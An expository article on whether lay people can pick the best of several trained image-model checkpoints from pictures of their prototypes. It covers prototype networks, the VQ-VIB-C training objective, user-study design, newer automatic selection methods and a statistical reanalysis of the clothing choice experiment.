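# Can non-experts choose the right trained model from pictures of its prototypes? The experiments and how they are designed

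## Prototypes, model choice and the parts of a user study

Interpretability research tries to help people understand how machine-learning models work. Some of its methods produce pictures of what a model has learned, called prototypes or feature visualisations. Someone who knows the task but has no training in machine learning could compare these pictures for several models and choose one.

Suppose someone wants software that sorts photographs of clothes into tops, shoes and everything else, but has labelled only one or two photographs for each group. They can choose from four models, all trained on ten kinds of garment, from T-shirts to ankle boots, that differ in how much detail they keep. Each model is shown as a row of small pictures of its prototypes. A detailed model has many pictures, perhaps including two sorts of handbag, while a coarse one may use a single picture for T-shirts,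 pullovers, coats, shirts and dresses. In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions*, Peng, Tucker and colleagues (2023) gave a version of this choice to 80 people recruited online.

A trained model is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers adjusted by training on example data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. In an image model, the encoder turns a picture into an internal representation, which is a list of numbers (32 in the clothing models). A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved at one moment of its training, and the four clothing models are checkpoints. Fine-tuning is further training for a new task. In the clothing case, the encoder stays the same, and a new output network learns from the few labelled photographs to sort the encoder's representations into tops, shoes and the other categories. The person is therefore choosing an encoder, and the accuracy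 that matters is the accuracy after fine-tuning.

### What the pictures show

A prototype is a stored example or learned vector that a model uses to stand for a group of inputs. Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) point out in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* that the word has other meanings in machine learning, such as the average of several examples, which need not look like anything recognizable.

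The easiest prototypes to picture are pieces of training images. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced ProtoPNet, a network that identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photograph with stored parts of other photographs. The encoder divides an image into a grid of patches and represents each patch as a vector. Every bird species has ten prototype vectors. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) explains that training finds the patch in the training images nearest to each prototype vector and makes the prototype identical to that patch's vector, so the prototype can be displayed as the patch. To classify a new photograph, the network measures the photograph's similarity to each prototype and adds up the weighted similarities for each species.

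Li and colleagues instead drew their prototypes with a decoder, a second network that rebuilds an image from its representation. Their encoder $f$ compresses a handwritten digit of 784 pixels into 40 numbers, and the decoder $g$ turns 40 numbers back into a digit. A prototype $p_j$ is also a list of 40 numbers, which the network learns during training. The network classifies a digit $x$ by its squared distances to the prototypes, $\|f(x)-p_j\|^2$, and $g(p_j)$ is the picture that people see. An arbitrary list of numbers might decode into a smudge, so the training procedure penalises the average distance from each prototype to its nearest encoded training image:

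$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_i\|p_j-f(x_i)\|^2$$

Here $m$ is the number of prototypes. A matching penalty keeps every training image close to some prototype. The network classified 99.22% of test digits correctly, almost the same as the 99.23% for an ordinary network without prototypes.

The clothing prototypes are also decoded pictures. This matters for model choice because, as Peng and colleagues observe, using a training image as the prototype makes it harder to see that one prototype covers more than one concept. For example, a photograph of one bird doesn't show that the same prototype also represents insects. *Prototype-Based Methods in Explainable AI and Emerging Opportunities in the Geosciences* (2024) notes a compensating advantage of ProtoPNet's patches: anyone can trace them to an actual place in the training data.

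A feature visualisation is an image that someone makes or selects to show what strongly activates a part of a network. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, describe the usual way of making one. Let $a(x)$ be the activation of some unit, say a single artificial neuron, for the image $x$. Start from random pixels, compute how the activation would change with each pixel, move the pixels a small step $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises it, and repeat:

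$$x_{t+1}=x_t+\epsilon\,\frac{\partial a(x_t)}{\partial x_t}$$

The network does not change. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) still describes the same method. Without further constraints, the method often produces fine-grained noise that activates the unit strongly but that a person can't recognize as anything, so researchers add a penalty for unnatural images, such as ones that aren't smooth. Li and colleagues object that the result then mixes what the network computes with the effects of the penalty. Selecting real photographs that activate the unit avoids this problem but is still ambiguous, because a unit that responds to a photograph of a bird on a branch may be responding to the branch.

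Researchers have nonetheless had high hopes for feature visualisation. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) collects statements from the literature, including the claim that the method helps show what a network detects. Even if it does, a lay person may not be able to tell what the network detects by looking at the picture.

An explanation here is anything that people see in order to learn how a model works or why it gave an output. Prototypes of the kind Li and colleagues build are part of the model's own calculation, whereas a synthesised image is made afterwards and concerns one unit at a time. A saliency map highlights the parts of one input that most affected the model's output, such as the collar and sleeves in a photograph of a coat. In *Towards Human-Interpretable Prototypes for Visual Assessment of Image Classification Models*, Sinhamahapatra, Heidemann and colleagues (2022) call such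 explanations local and contrast them with global ones, which describe the model as a whole. Someone choosing a model for a whole wardrobe needs global information or many local explanations.

### When a person has to choose

The owner of the clothes can usually choose among the four models without looking at pictures of prototypes, by testing the models on some held-back labelled photographs and keeping the one with the best score. This test is unreliable when there are very few labels. Suppose one model sorts 80% of all clothes correctly, another sorts 60%, and the test uses three photographs. If the errors are independent, the worse model ties with or beats the better one about 46% of the time.

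Peng and colleagues had the same difficulty. With two labelled pictures per group, they trained on one and used the other to select an encoder, and the resulting models averaged 73% accuracy. Encoders at the right level of detail reached more than 80%, but the comparison somewhat favours them, because those models trained on both pictures and somebody had to know the right level of detail already. Automatic selection also improved fast, to 89% with five labelled pictures per group and 97% with fifty. A person choosing by eye could therefore help with the clothes only when there are very few labelled pictures, and labelling a few more would often make that help unnecessary.

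More labels do not help if the test data share a defect with the training data. In *Rashomon Sets for Prototypical-Part Networks*, Donnelly, McTavish and colleagues (2025) deliberately added a defect to a dataset of photographs of 200 bird species. They put a coloured square on every training image of the first 100 species, using a different colour for each species. A ProtoPNet trained on these images learned to rely on the squares, and some of its prototypes for the rhinoceros auklet showed an orange patch. If the test photographs had carried the same squares, the network could have scored well by relying on them, but a person who looked at the prototypes could still have noticed the problem.

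Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, argue that people need explanations when a problem is incompletely stated. They distinguish this from measurable uncertainty, such as the uncertainty in learning from a small data set. By that standard, the coloured squares give a stronger reason to look at prototypes than the clothes do.

Donnelly and colleagues also start from the observation that one task tends to have many different models that perform about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. The user's preference can then decide between them. Their software computes a large set of such models and lets the user reject prototypes that look wrong. It then returns a model that doesn't use those prototypes and performs nearly as well on the training data.

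### The parts of a user study

Researchers test whether people choose well by running a user study, in which they show participants some material and record what the participants do with it. The participants of interest here are non-experts, meaning people without training in machine learning, though they may know the subject matter very well. More people can recognize clothes than can tell a western grebe from its relatives, which is why Sinhamahapatra and colleagues used everyday objects in their study.

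The conditions of a study are the versions of the material that it compares. Peng and colleagues had four, pairing each of two kinds of model with each of two kinds of display. One display showed prototypes, and the other plotted reconstruction error, the mean squared difference between an image and the model's rebuilt version of it. This error is low when a model keeps a lot of detail. The plot was the baseline condition, which the comparison group sees in place of the explanation being tested. Without a baseline, a high score might just mean that the question was easy.

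Each participant sees only one condition in a between-subjects design and all of them in a within-subjects design. The clothing study varied the display between subjects, with 20 people in each group, but every participant answered questions about three different ways of grouping the clothes.

Researchers have to establish which model is the correct choice before they can score anyone's answer. For the clothes, they fine-tune the candidates and measure their accuracy on many labelled photographs, which gives them information the imagined user lacks. The correct choice can depend on the number of labels as well as the task. For sorting into all ten kinds of garment, the most detailed checkpoint is best. For sorting into broader groups such as tops and shoes, a coarser checkpoint is best when there are only a few labels, but with fifty per group the most detailed encoders come close to the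 best result.

Choice accuracy is the share of participants who pick the model that performs best on the stated task. If $N$ people take part, $c_i$ is the choice of person $i$ and $m^*$ is the best model, then

$$\text{choice accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[c_i=m^*]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. The chance level is the score that blind guessing would give on average: 25% with four models. In the clothing study 55% of the people who saw the better kind of prototypes chose correctly, against 10% of those who saw the error plot for the same models. Choice accuracy treats all wrong choices alike; regret, the performance of the best available model minus that of the chosen one, also counts how much a mistake costs.

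### What participants have to do

Choosing a model is only one of the tasks that researchers set. The clothing case can illustrate the main ones.

| Type of question | Example | What makes an answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | How useful is this picture for recognising a top? | Nothing; the answer is an opinion |
| Forward prediction | Here are the prototypes and a new photograph of a dress. Where will the program put it? | It matches the program's output, even if that output is a mistake |
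| Telling right outputs from wrong ones | The program put this boot with the shoes and this coat with "the rest". Which label is wrong? | It matches the true label |
| Spotting a flaw | Does any prototype show something other than clothing, such as a price tag? | It names a flaw that the researchers know about |
| Choosing a model | Which of these four programs will best sort tops, shoes and the rest? | It names the model with the highest measured accuracy |

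Doshi-Velez and Kim describe variants of several of these. In a counterfactual form of prediction, people say what would have to change in an input for the model to give a different output. In another test, people separate a model's true output from a corrupted one. They also give an example in which people pick the better of two explanations. This resembles model choice but is closer to a rating, because the participants judge the explanations and nobody checks how the models perform.

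The same prototypes can do well on one type of question and poorly on another. Sinhamahapatra and colleagues showed 15 people prototypes for ten classes of everyday objects. Participants guessed the class correctly from ProtoPNet's prototypes 98% of the time, but only 27% of those prototypes were rated fully useful. Guessing one class out of ten is fairly easy, since one revealing picture may be enough. Neither figure measures whether participants could have picked the better of two networks.

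How well participants spot flaws depends on what they already know. Donnelly and colleagues asked 31 people from Prolific, a recruitment website, to remove every prototype that focused entirely on one of the coloured squares. They removed about 81 prototypes on average (standard deviation about 45). Because participants knew from the instructions what to look for, the task measured how well people find a flaw already described to them. Discovering an unknown flaw is presumably harder. A prototype that looks wrong may also contribute to a model's accuracy. When the same researchers removed nine suspect prototypes from a skin-cancer model, accuracy rose slightly, from 70.4% to 71.0%. When they removed a tenth prototype despite their software's warning, it fell to 57.9%.

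### Three levels of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim classify evaluations by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. In the standard example, which *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) repeats, doctors make diagnoses with the help of a system and researchers compare their performance with a reasonable baseline. Doshi-Velez and Kim consider human-written explanations an important baseline for this kind of evaluation. For the clothes, that would mean comparing the prototypes with a short description of each model, written by somebody who knows it.

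Human-grounded evaluation simplifies the task but keeps its essence, so that lay people can take part. It costs less and allows more participants. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation Benchmark for Local Explanations of Machine Learning* (2018) also associates it with non-experts and simplified tasks. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A researcher computes a formal property that stands in for quality, such as how few prototypes a model uses. Doshi-Velez and Kim think this is most appropriate once experiments with people have already validated that kind of model.

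Model choice can be studied at either of the levels that involve people, human-grounded or application-grounded. The clothing study is human-grounded because its participants had no clothes to sort and never used the model they picked. It is still closer to an application than forward prediction is, because it ends in a decision that a real user might face. An application-grounded version would recruit people who have their own photographs to sort, let each of them choose a model, and measure how well that model sorts them.

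## How models at different levels of detail are trained and drawn

One training run can produce models at many levels of detail. Peng and colleagues train a network to recognise the ten kinds of garment, then slowly increase a penalty that makes it keep less detail, saving checkpoints along the way. They call the network the Vector-Quantized Variational Information Bottleneck – Categorical (VQ-VIB-C). An information bottleneck limits how much a network can pass on about its input. Vector quantization does this by replacing each input's representation with an entry from a limited list of vectors, and "categorical" refers to how the network picks that entry.

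### From a photograph to a prototype

The encoder's 32 numbers for a photograph $x$ form a vector $h(x)$. The network also has a codebook, which is a list of 1,000 vectors of the same length that it learns during training. These vectors, $\zeta_1,\zeta_2,\dots$, are the prototypes. The encoder picks one of them at random, and nearer prototypes are more likely:

$$P(\zeta_j\mid x)=\frac{e^{-\|h(x)-\zeta_j\|^2}}{\sum_l e^{-\|h(x)-\zeta_l\|^2}}$$

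Suppose there are only two prototypes, at squared distances of 0.5 and 2 from the photograph's vector. Their weights are $e^{-0.5}\approx 0.61$ and $e^{-2}\approx 0.14$, which give probabilities of about 0.82 and 0.18. Entropy measures how uncertain the assignment is:

$$H=-0.82\log_2 0.82-0.18\log_2 0.18\approx 0.69\text{ bits}$$

A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. If training moved the vector until the squared distances were 0.1 and 4, the nearer prototype would have a probability of 0.98 and the entropy would fall to about 0.14 bits.

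The chosen prototype then replaces $h(x)$. The rest of the network receives only the prototype, so it can't distinguish two photographs assigned to the same one. An output network predicts the garment, and a decoder redraws the photograph. To see what a prototype looks like, the researchers run it through the decoder. Training reduces the decoder's squared error, which is smallest when the decoder draws the average of the photographs assigned to the prototype. A prototype for one kind of handbag therefore looks like a handbag, while one that covers shirts and dresses looks like something in between.

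These decoded pictures exist only for the clothes. Peng and colleagues also used CIFAR100, which has small photographs in 100 classes, and iNaturalist, which has photographs of 1,010 species. For both, they fed the network 512 numbers that an existing image model had computed from each photograph, so the decoder rebuilds those numbers, not an image. They illustrated each iNaturalist prototype with the nearest training photograph instead.

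### What the training objective rewards

When each photograph gets a single prototype, training adjusts VQ-VIB-C to make the following quantity as large as possible, on average over the photographs:

$$\lambda_U U-\lambda_I R-\lambda_H H-K$$

The utility $U$ is high when the output network names the right garment. $R$ is the reconstruction error and $H$ is the entropy of the assignment, so $\lambda_H$ sets the strength of the entropy penalty. The last term keeps photographs and prototypes close together:

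$$K=\|\zeta(x)-\mathrm{sg}[h(x)]\|^2+\tfrac{1}{4}\,\|h(x)-\mathrm{sg}[\zeta(x)]\|^2$$

Here $\zeta(x)$ is the chosen prototype, and sg means that training treats the quantity in brackets as fixed. The first part of $K$ therefore moves the prototype towards the photograph's vector, and the second part, which has a quarter of the weight, moves the vector towards the prototype.

For the clothes, $\lambda_U$ and $\lambda_I$ stay at 10 while $\lambda_H$ starts at 0.001. Once the network classifies about 90% of the garments correctly, the researchers raise $\lambda_H$ in small steps until accuracy drops to 10%, the level expected from guessing. The run takes about five minutes on a desktop computer with a graphics card and produces a wide range of checkpoints.

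The entropy penalty penalises uncertain assignments, so a network could in principle satisfy it with hundreds of prototypes, provided they were far enough apart that every assignment was nearly certain. But a photograph that lies between two neighbouring prototypes has an uncertain assignment, and the network can remove the uncertainty by assigning all such photographs to one of the two. Keeping both is worthwhile only while the gain in classification and reconstruction exceeds the added entropy penalty. Similar garments should therefore merge first, and the decoded pictures fit this. The tops and dresses come to share a prototype, and by the end of training a single prototype represents all the garments.

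The older version of the network behaves differently. Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human-Agent Communication via the Information Bottleneck Principle*, introduced it to study how artificial agents develop signals for communicating with each other. Peng and colleagues call it VQ-VIB-N, for "normal", because its encoder outputs the mean $\mu$ and spread $\sigma$ of a normal distribution. It draws a random point from that distribution and takes the nearest prototype. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far this distribution is from a standard normal one:

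$$D_{KL}=\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i\left(\mu_i^2+\sigma_i^2-1-\ln\sigma_i^2\right)$$

The penalty is zero when every mean is 0 and every spread is 1, so a strong penalty gives every photograph nearly the same distribution. The random point then carries almost no information about the garment and can land near any of many prototypes. Each prototype receives a mixture of all the garments, so the decoder draws a blurred image for each one. The final VQ-VIB-N checkpoint still has many prototypes, but all of them are blurred.

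In an experiment by Tucker and colleagues where agents communicated about colours, the same kind of penalty did reduce the number of signal clusters, for example by merging yellow with orange. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the clothing result, because a cluster can contain many codebook vectors.

Part of the difference comes from what the two penalties measure. Representational complexity is the mutual information between input and representation, which is the number of bits the representation carries about the input. For VQ-VIB-C, it is bounded above by the divergence between the assignment probabilities and an even spread over all $C$ prototypes. This divergence equals $\log_2 C-H$, where $H$ is the entropy of the assignment probabilities, so in the example with two prototypes it is $1-0.69=0.31$ bits. Lowering this bound raises the entropy, whereas the entropy penalty lowers it.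 Either penalty can lead to a representation that carries no information, but the entropy penalty does so by assigning every photograph to the same prototype, and the complexity penalty by assigning each photograph to a random one. Someone looking at the pictures can see the merging only in the first case.

Peng and colleagues also trained VQ-VIB-C with the complexity penalty to test how much the choice of penalty mattered. On the clothing data, it lost most of its advantage over VQ-VIB-N. On a task with 20 groups of CIFAR100 classes, VQ-VIB-C reached about 38% accuracy with the entropy penalty and about 14% with the complexity penalty. Adding an entropy penalty to VQ-VIB-N raised its accuracy only slightly, to about 16%, partly because its design allows only an estimate of the entropy.

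### How detail affects accuracy with few labels

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned each checkpoint on $k$ labelled examples per group, with $k$ between 1 and 50. They trained five models of each kind and ran ten trials per encoder, since the result depends heavily on which examples are labelled. They found that an output network trained on two positive examples and no negative ones sometimes recognised the negatives almost perfectly, apparently because its random starting state happened to suit the encoder. They removed this error by multiplying every number in the representations by 5 and adding 1.

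When sorting clothes into tops, shoes and other with one label per group, VQ-VIB-C reached about 70% accuracy at an intermediate level of detail. The best VQ-VIB-N checkpoints reached about 55%. The $\beta$-VAE, a network that also draws a random point from a normal distribution but has no codebook, reached 40%. Four of the ten garment types are tops, so if all types are equally common, always answering "top" would also score 40%.

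With too much detail, each label covers too little. If a checkpoint has twenty prototypes for tops, one labelled T-shirt gives the group of only one prototype, and the output network must infer the groups of the other nineteen from their position. If all the tops share a prototype, that label covers them all. Merging doesn't take the user's groups into account, so a model with too little detail can combine clothes from different groups. The coarse prototype that covers T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts also covers dresses, which belong to "other" in this task. More labels cannot separate them afterwards, and if the output network classifies that prototype as a top, a tenth of the clothes will be wrong.

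The same pattern appeared when the researchers sorted CIFAR100 into living and non-living things. With one label per group, VQ-VIB-C's accuracy rose to about 70% as detail fell and then declined, while the $\beta$-VAE barely exceeded the 50% expected from guessing. With 50 labels per group, the improvement flattened out and the gap between the networks narrowed. On iNaturalist, less detail also improved sorting into animals, plants and fungi when there was one label per group. One coarse checkpoint had only two prototypes left, which roughly separated plants from animals.

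On the 20-way CIFAR100 task, accuracy fell steadily as the models lost detail, with no peak along the way. Peng and colleagues find this unsurprising, because two of the 20 groups are both kinds of vehicle, and learning to compress images would not lead a network to separate them. A coarse model therefore helps only if its merged prototypes happen to match the groups a user wants. When they don't, the most detailed checkpoint is the right choice even with very few labels, and users can choose it without looking at pictures.

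VQ-VIB-C never reached reconstruction errors as low as the $\beta$-VAE's, and the $\beta$-VAE did better when the task was to name all 1,010 species with plenty of labels. Giving each photograph two or four prototypes instead of one let the network keep more detail but lowered accuracy after fine-tuning.

### Choosing a checkpoint without a person

The simplest automatic rule is to take the most detailed encoder. Choosing this way requires no labels. On the clothes, the rule did clearly worse than the best choice when there were up to five labels per group, but came close to it with 50.

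The usual alternative is to choose a model by validating on held-back labels. Peng and colleagues report the average accuracy of the models chosen this way. They hold back one example per group from the total shown.

| Labels per group, including the one held back | Clothes | CIFAR100, living or not | iNaturalist, coarse groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 71% | 65% |
| 5 | 89% | 79% | 79% |
| 10 | 93% | 83% | 89% |
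| 50 | 97% | 90% | 90% |

With two labels per group, validation on the clothes has only three photographs to test on, so many checkpoints will tie. The resulting 73% is below the 80% or more possible at the right level of detail. With ten labels per group, holding back five examples instead of one changed the averages by only one percentage point, up for the clothes and down for the other two.

An even easier solution for this task is to keep the original network's ten-way output and rename the answers, turning "pullover" into "top", since the groups are made up of garments the network already recognises. This takes no new labels, and a network that classifies 90% of images correctly into the ten garments must classify at least 90% correctly into the three groups. The clothing task is therefore only a stand-in for cases where the old classes are unavailable or don't add up to the new groups.

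### Selection methods from 2025 and 2026

Newer methods get more information from each label. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) uses the candidate models' predictions to choose which examples a person should label. Its method, CODA, first has every model classify the unlabelled data and treats their combined answer as provisionally correct. From this it estimates which classes each model tends to confuse and how likely each model is to be the best. It then requests the label that should most reduce uncertainty about which model is best, updates the estimates and repeats. In tests on 26 tasks, CODA needed fewer than 25 labels more than half the time to find a model within one percentage point of the best.

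For the clothes, 25 labels is about eight per group, and ordinary validation already works well with that many. CODA also needs candidates that already output the wanted classes, whereas a clothing checkpoint has no output for "top" until someone fine-tunes it. CODA can do much worse than labelling examples at random, with 6.1 and 2.3 times the total regret over the first 100 labels on two text-classification tasks with very unequal classes. The saving in labels extends beyond images. *Select-LLM*, the method in *Large Language Model Selection with Limited Annotations* (2026), identified the best language model on 23 datasets with 15% to 82% fewer labels than the strongest competing method.

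Another option is to combine several checkpoints. *ε-Seg++* (2026) tests this on a network that outlines structures in electron-microscope images. With 20,000 training annotations and 5,000 for validation, the best checkpoint scored 0.830 on an overlap measure from 0 to 1, and the five best together scored 0.835. The average gain is small, but when the validation set was unlucky, combining checkpoints improved the score by up to 0.19. Nobody appears to have tried this on the clothing checkpoints, where an unlucky validation set is the main problem.

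Other researchers score pre-trained models without fine-tuning them. *Occam's model* (2025) comes closest to the reasoning behind the clothing experiment, since it gives higher scores to encoders whose representations already have a simple structure relative to the wanted labels. Such scores are hard to trust when the candidates are similar, and the clothing checkpoints all have the same size and architecture. In *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025) found that ranking models in the same order for every task, with large models at the top, agreed with the true ranking far better than any of six published scores did (0.91 against 0.57 for the best score, where 1 is perfect agreement). When they removed the largest models to make the sizes more alike, none of the scores was reliable. A simpler method may work better. *k-NN as a Simple and Effective Estimator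 of Transferability* (2025) compares 23 scores in over 42,000 experiments and finds that all of them do worse than checking whether an example's nearest neighbours in the representation share its label, though this check still needs labels.

Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026), in *IdEst*, choose a model without using any labels. They estimate the intrinsic dimension of each model's representations, roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary, and pick the model with the lowest. They estimate it by joining $n$ representations with the shortest possible network of lines and measuring how its total length grows with $n$. For points spread over a $d$-dimensional surface, the length grows like $n^{(d-1)/d}$. Across 33 pre-trained image models, lower dimension went with higher accuracy (a rank correlation of about −0.8). Among versions of one model whose accuracy ranged from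 49.0% to 66.5%, the method picked one with 66.4%. For two other models, it picked versions with 65.5% when the best had 69.1%.

An independent comparison is less favourable to IdEst. *The Cross-Architecture Substrate* (2026), a preprint, reports that its own label-free score had an agreement of 0.50 with the true ranking, 3.3 times that of IdEst, and that an older score that uses labels reached 0.63. The 0.50 may be optimistic, because the preprint's score failed in its original form and succeeded only after a revision.

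IdEst has a more basic limitation for the clothes, because it computes its score from the encoder and the photographs without using the wanted groups. It therefore recommends the same checkpoint for sorting into ten types of garment as for sorting into tops, shoes and other, even though the best checkpoint differs between the two when there are few labels. A person who knows the groups can take them into account before anyone has labelled a photograph.

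## The experiment in which people chose one of four clothing models

Peng and colleagues tested whether people can take the groups into account in this way. They described a grouping and asked participants which of four checkpoints would sort the clothes best. With VQ-VIB-C prototypes, 55% of answers were correct, compared with 10% with the error plot. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it comes from a single question, and participants had already learned how to answer it from the instructions.

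### What the participants saw and did

The participants came from Prolific, half men and half women. All were adult native English speakers living in the United States, the United Kingdom or Ireland. The survey took about five minutes and paid about $12 an hour. Most participants were probably non-experts, but this is an assumption, because Peng and colleagues mention no screening for machine-learning training and the survey contains no question about it.

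Peng and colleagues assigned each person at random to one of four groups of 20. Two groups saw checkpoints of VQ-VIB-C, whose prototypes merge as the network loses detail. The other two saw checkpoints of VQ-VIB-N, whose prototypes blur instead. For each network, one group saw the decoded prototypes and the other saw a graph of reconstruction error over training, with the four checkpoints marked.

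In the published version, Peng and colleagues label the checkpoints a to d. Checkpoint a comes from near the start of training. Checkpoint b has the lowest reconstruction error, so it keeps the most detail. Checkpoint c has an intermediate error, and d comes from the end of training, when VQ-VIB-C uses a single prototype for all the clothes.

Participants first read that a computer program is good at sorting clothes into ten types, and were asked to imagine wanting broader groups instead. They then read that the best display to choose is one that can represent the requested categories and "has the fewest representations, while still having enough representations to distinguish between categories". Next, they saw two worked examples, each with the right answer and the reasons for it. They then answered three questions in random order, each with a different grouping, without learning whether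 they were right.

| Grouping | Categories | Correct checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday | T-shirt, pullover, coat, shirt / sandal, sneaker, ankle boot / trouser, dress, bag | c |
| Ten types | Each type of garment separately | b |
| Mixed | T-shirt, trouser, sandal / pullover, dress, sneaker / coat, shirt, bag, ankle boot | b |

The mixed grouping has only three categories, like the everyday one, but it needs a detailed model because it separates garments that look alike and merge early, such as T-shirts and pullovers.

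Someone who always picks the most detailed model therefore gets two of the three questions right without reading the categories. Only the question about the everyday grouping distinguishes that person from someone who matches the model to the task, so Peng and colleagues treated it as their main question. The other two questions are useful because they identify anyone who always picks c.

### How many chose correctly

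Peng and colleagues report the percentage of correct answers in each group. With 20 people per group, each percentage corresponds to a whole number of people.

| Network and display | Everyday | Ten types | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-VIB-C, prototypes | 11 (55%) | 15 (75%) | 18 (90%) |
| VQ-VIB-C, error plot | 2 (10%) | 14 (70%) | 17 (85%) |
| VQ-VIB-N, prototypes | 2 (10%) | 18 (90%) | 18 (90%) |
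| VQ-VIB-N, error plot | 2 (10%) | 16 (80%) | 17 (85%) |

The benefit of the VQ-VIB-C prototypes appears only in the everyday grouping. On each of the other questions, the group that saw them gave one more correct answer than the group that saw the error plot for the same network. Twenty people who always chose b would have given 40 correct answers out of 60. The VQ-VIB-C prototype group gave 44, and the other groups gave between 33 and 38 (own calculation).

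The three groups that scored 10% did worse than guessing. Together, their 60 members gave six correct answers, while guessing among four options would give about 15. The probability of six or fewer by guessing is about 0.3% (own calculation). Something was drawing these people towards a wrong answer, and Peng and colleagues report that people who saw the error plot often picked b. The VQ-VIB-C groups differed by 45 percentage points, of which 30 are an improvement on guessing and 15 arise because the comparison group did worse than guessing.

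Of the 20 people who saw the better prototypes, 11 identified the right level of detail. The other nine chose wrongly, even though they had just read the rule and two worked examples. Peng and colleagues nevertheless conclude that users were able to identify the right level.

### How firm the numbers are

To compare the two VQ-VIB-C groups on the everyday question, Peng and colleagues used Fisher's exact test. It gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if the display made no difference. Of the 40 people in the two groups, 13 chose correctly. If the display made no difference, those 13 would be a random selection from the 40, and the probability that at least 11 of them had seen prototypes would be

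$$\sum_{x=11}^{13}\frac{\binom{20}{x}\binom{20}{13-x}}{\binom{40}{13}}\approx 0.003$$

Including equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of about 0.006 (own calculation), which agrees with the $p<0.01$ that Peng and colleagues report. The test suits small groups because it counts the possible splits instead of using an approximation that needs large samples. But in small groups, a few people can change the result. If three of the 11 had chosen another checkpoint, the p-value would have been about 0.065, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

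A Wilson interval shows how uncertain each percentage is. For an observed share $\hat p$ among $n$ people, its 95% version, with $z=1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 11 of 20 people, the interval runs from about 34% to 74%, entirely above the 25% expected from guessing. For 2 of 20, it runs from about 3% to 30% (own calculation for both intervals). Because this range includes 25%, a single group with 10% correct might have been guessing and had bad luck, although three such groups together are hard to explain that way. A related method gives a range of 16 to 65 percentage points for the difference between the two groups.

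Peng and colleagues' standard errors for their percentages are too small. The standard error of a share is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is about 0.11 for 55% of 20 people, but they give 0.06. All 12 of their printed values match $p(1-p)/\sqrt{n}$, so they seem to have divided the variance by $\sqrt{n}$ instead of the standard deviation. For the groups at 10%, they give 0.02, and the correct value is about 0.07. The mistake makes the percentages look two to three times as precise as they are. It doesn't affect the result of Fisher's test, which doesn't use the standard errors.

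Peng and colleagues also fitted a mixed-effects model to all 240 answers. It predicts the probability of a correct answer by adding up several terms:

$$\text{base}+\text{group}+\text{question}+\text{interaction}+\text{participant}$$

The participant term accounts for some people being better at the task overall, since each person answered three questions. The baseline is the VQ-VIB-C error-plot group's accuracy on the ten-type question, which was 0.70. Moving to the prototype group adds 0.05, and moving to the everyday question subtracts 0.60. Without an interaction, the predicted accuracy for the prototype group on the everyday question would be 0.15. The observed accuracy was 0.55, so the interaction is 0.40.

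Prototypes raised accuracy by 45 points on the everyday question and by 5 points on the ten-type question. The interaction is the difference between those two gains, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.73 ($p=0.017$). The only other significant effect was that the everyday question was harder. The estimated variation between participants was close to zero.

This model assumes that the answers vary equally in every group and on every question, but right-or-wrong answers vary most when about half are right and much less when nearly all or nearly none are. Using a separate variance for each of the four percentages, and treating the answers as independent, widens the interval to about 0.01 to 0.79 (own calculation). So it is uncertain how much more prototypes help on the everyday question than on the others. Fisher's test gives firmer evidence that they help on the everyday question at all.

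All these calculations concern what would happen if other people answered the same questions. They don't show how prototypes would affect choices for other groupings. The study has a sample of one for that question, because the everyday grouping was the only one for which the most detailed model wasn't the correct answer.

### What the instructions gave away

The rule in the instructions leads almost directly to the intended answer. A participant has to notice that c has fewer pictures than b and check that c still has separate pictures for tops, shoes and other things.

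The worked examples give practice in doing this and show when a display may merge different garments. In one, T-shirts, shirts and pullovers form one group and purses another. Participants read that the second of three displays is best because it separates the two groups with few pictures, while the first has more pictures than necessary and the third is too simple. In the other example, T-shirts form a separate group from pullovers and shirts. Now the first display is best, because it is the only one that separates T-shirts from the other tops.

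Participants had also seen a grouping very close to the everyday one. To explain broader groups, the introduction put T-shirts, shirts, pullovers and dresses in one group, shoes and boots in another, and bags and trousers in a third. This puts eight of the ten garment types in the same groups as the main question, but it places dresses with the tops and leaves out coats. The introduction doesn't reveal which checkpoint to choose, but it may have made the everyday grouping seem like the normal one.

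The instructions can't explain the whole result, because Peng and colleagues describe the surveys for the four groups as similar, yet the people who saw VQ-VIB-N prototypes scored only 10%. The rule is hard to apply to VQ-VIB-N because its checkpoints differ more in how blurred the pictures are than in how many there are. The same kind of display helped with one network but not with the other. A tool that shows prototypes would need a network that loses detail in a way people can see.

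Teaching the rule is defensible in practice, because any real tool could teach it too. But the rule is correct only when there are few labelled photographs, and the survey never mentions labels or fine-tuning. A participant who imagined having plenty of labelled photographs would therefore have had good reason to choose b.

The survey's opening gives another reason to choose b, because the most detailed checkpoint is the safest choice for anyone who only plans to rename the program's ten answers. Without the rule, then, the survey doesn't contain enough information to make c the correct answer. Peng and colleagues scored whether people could apply the rule to the pictures.

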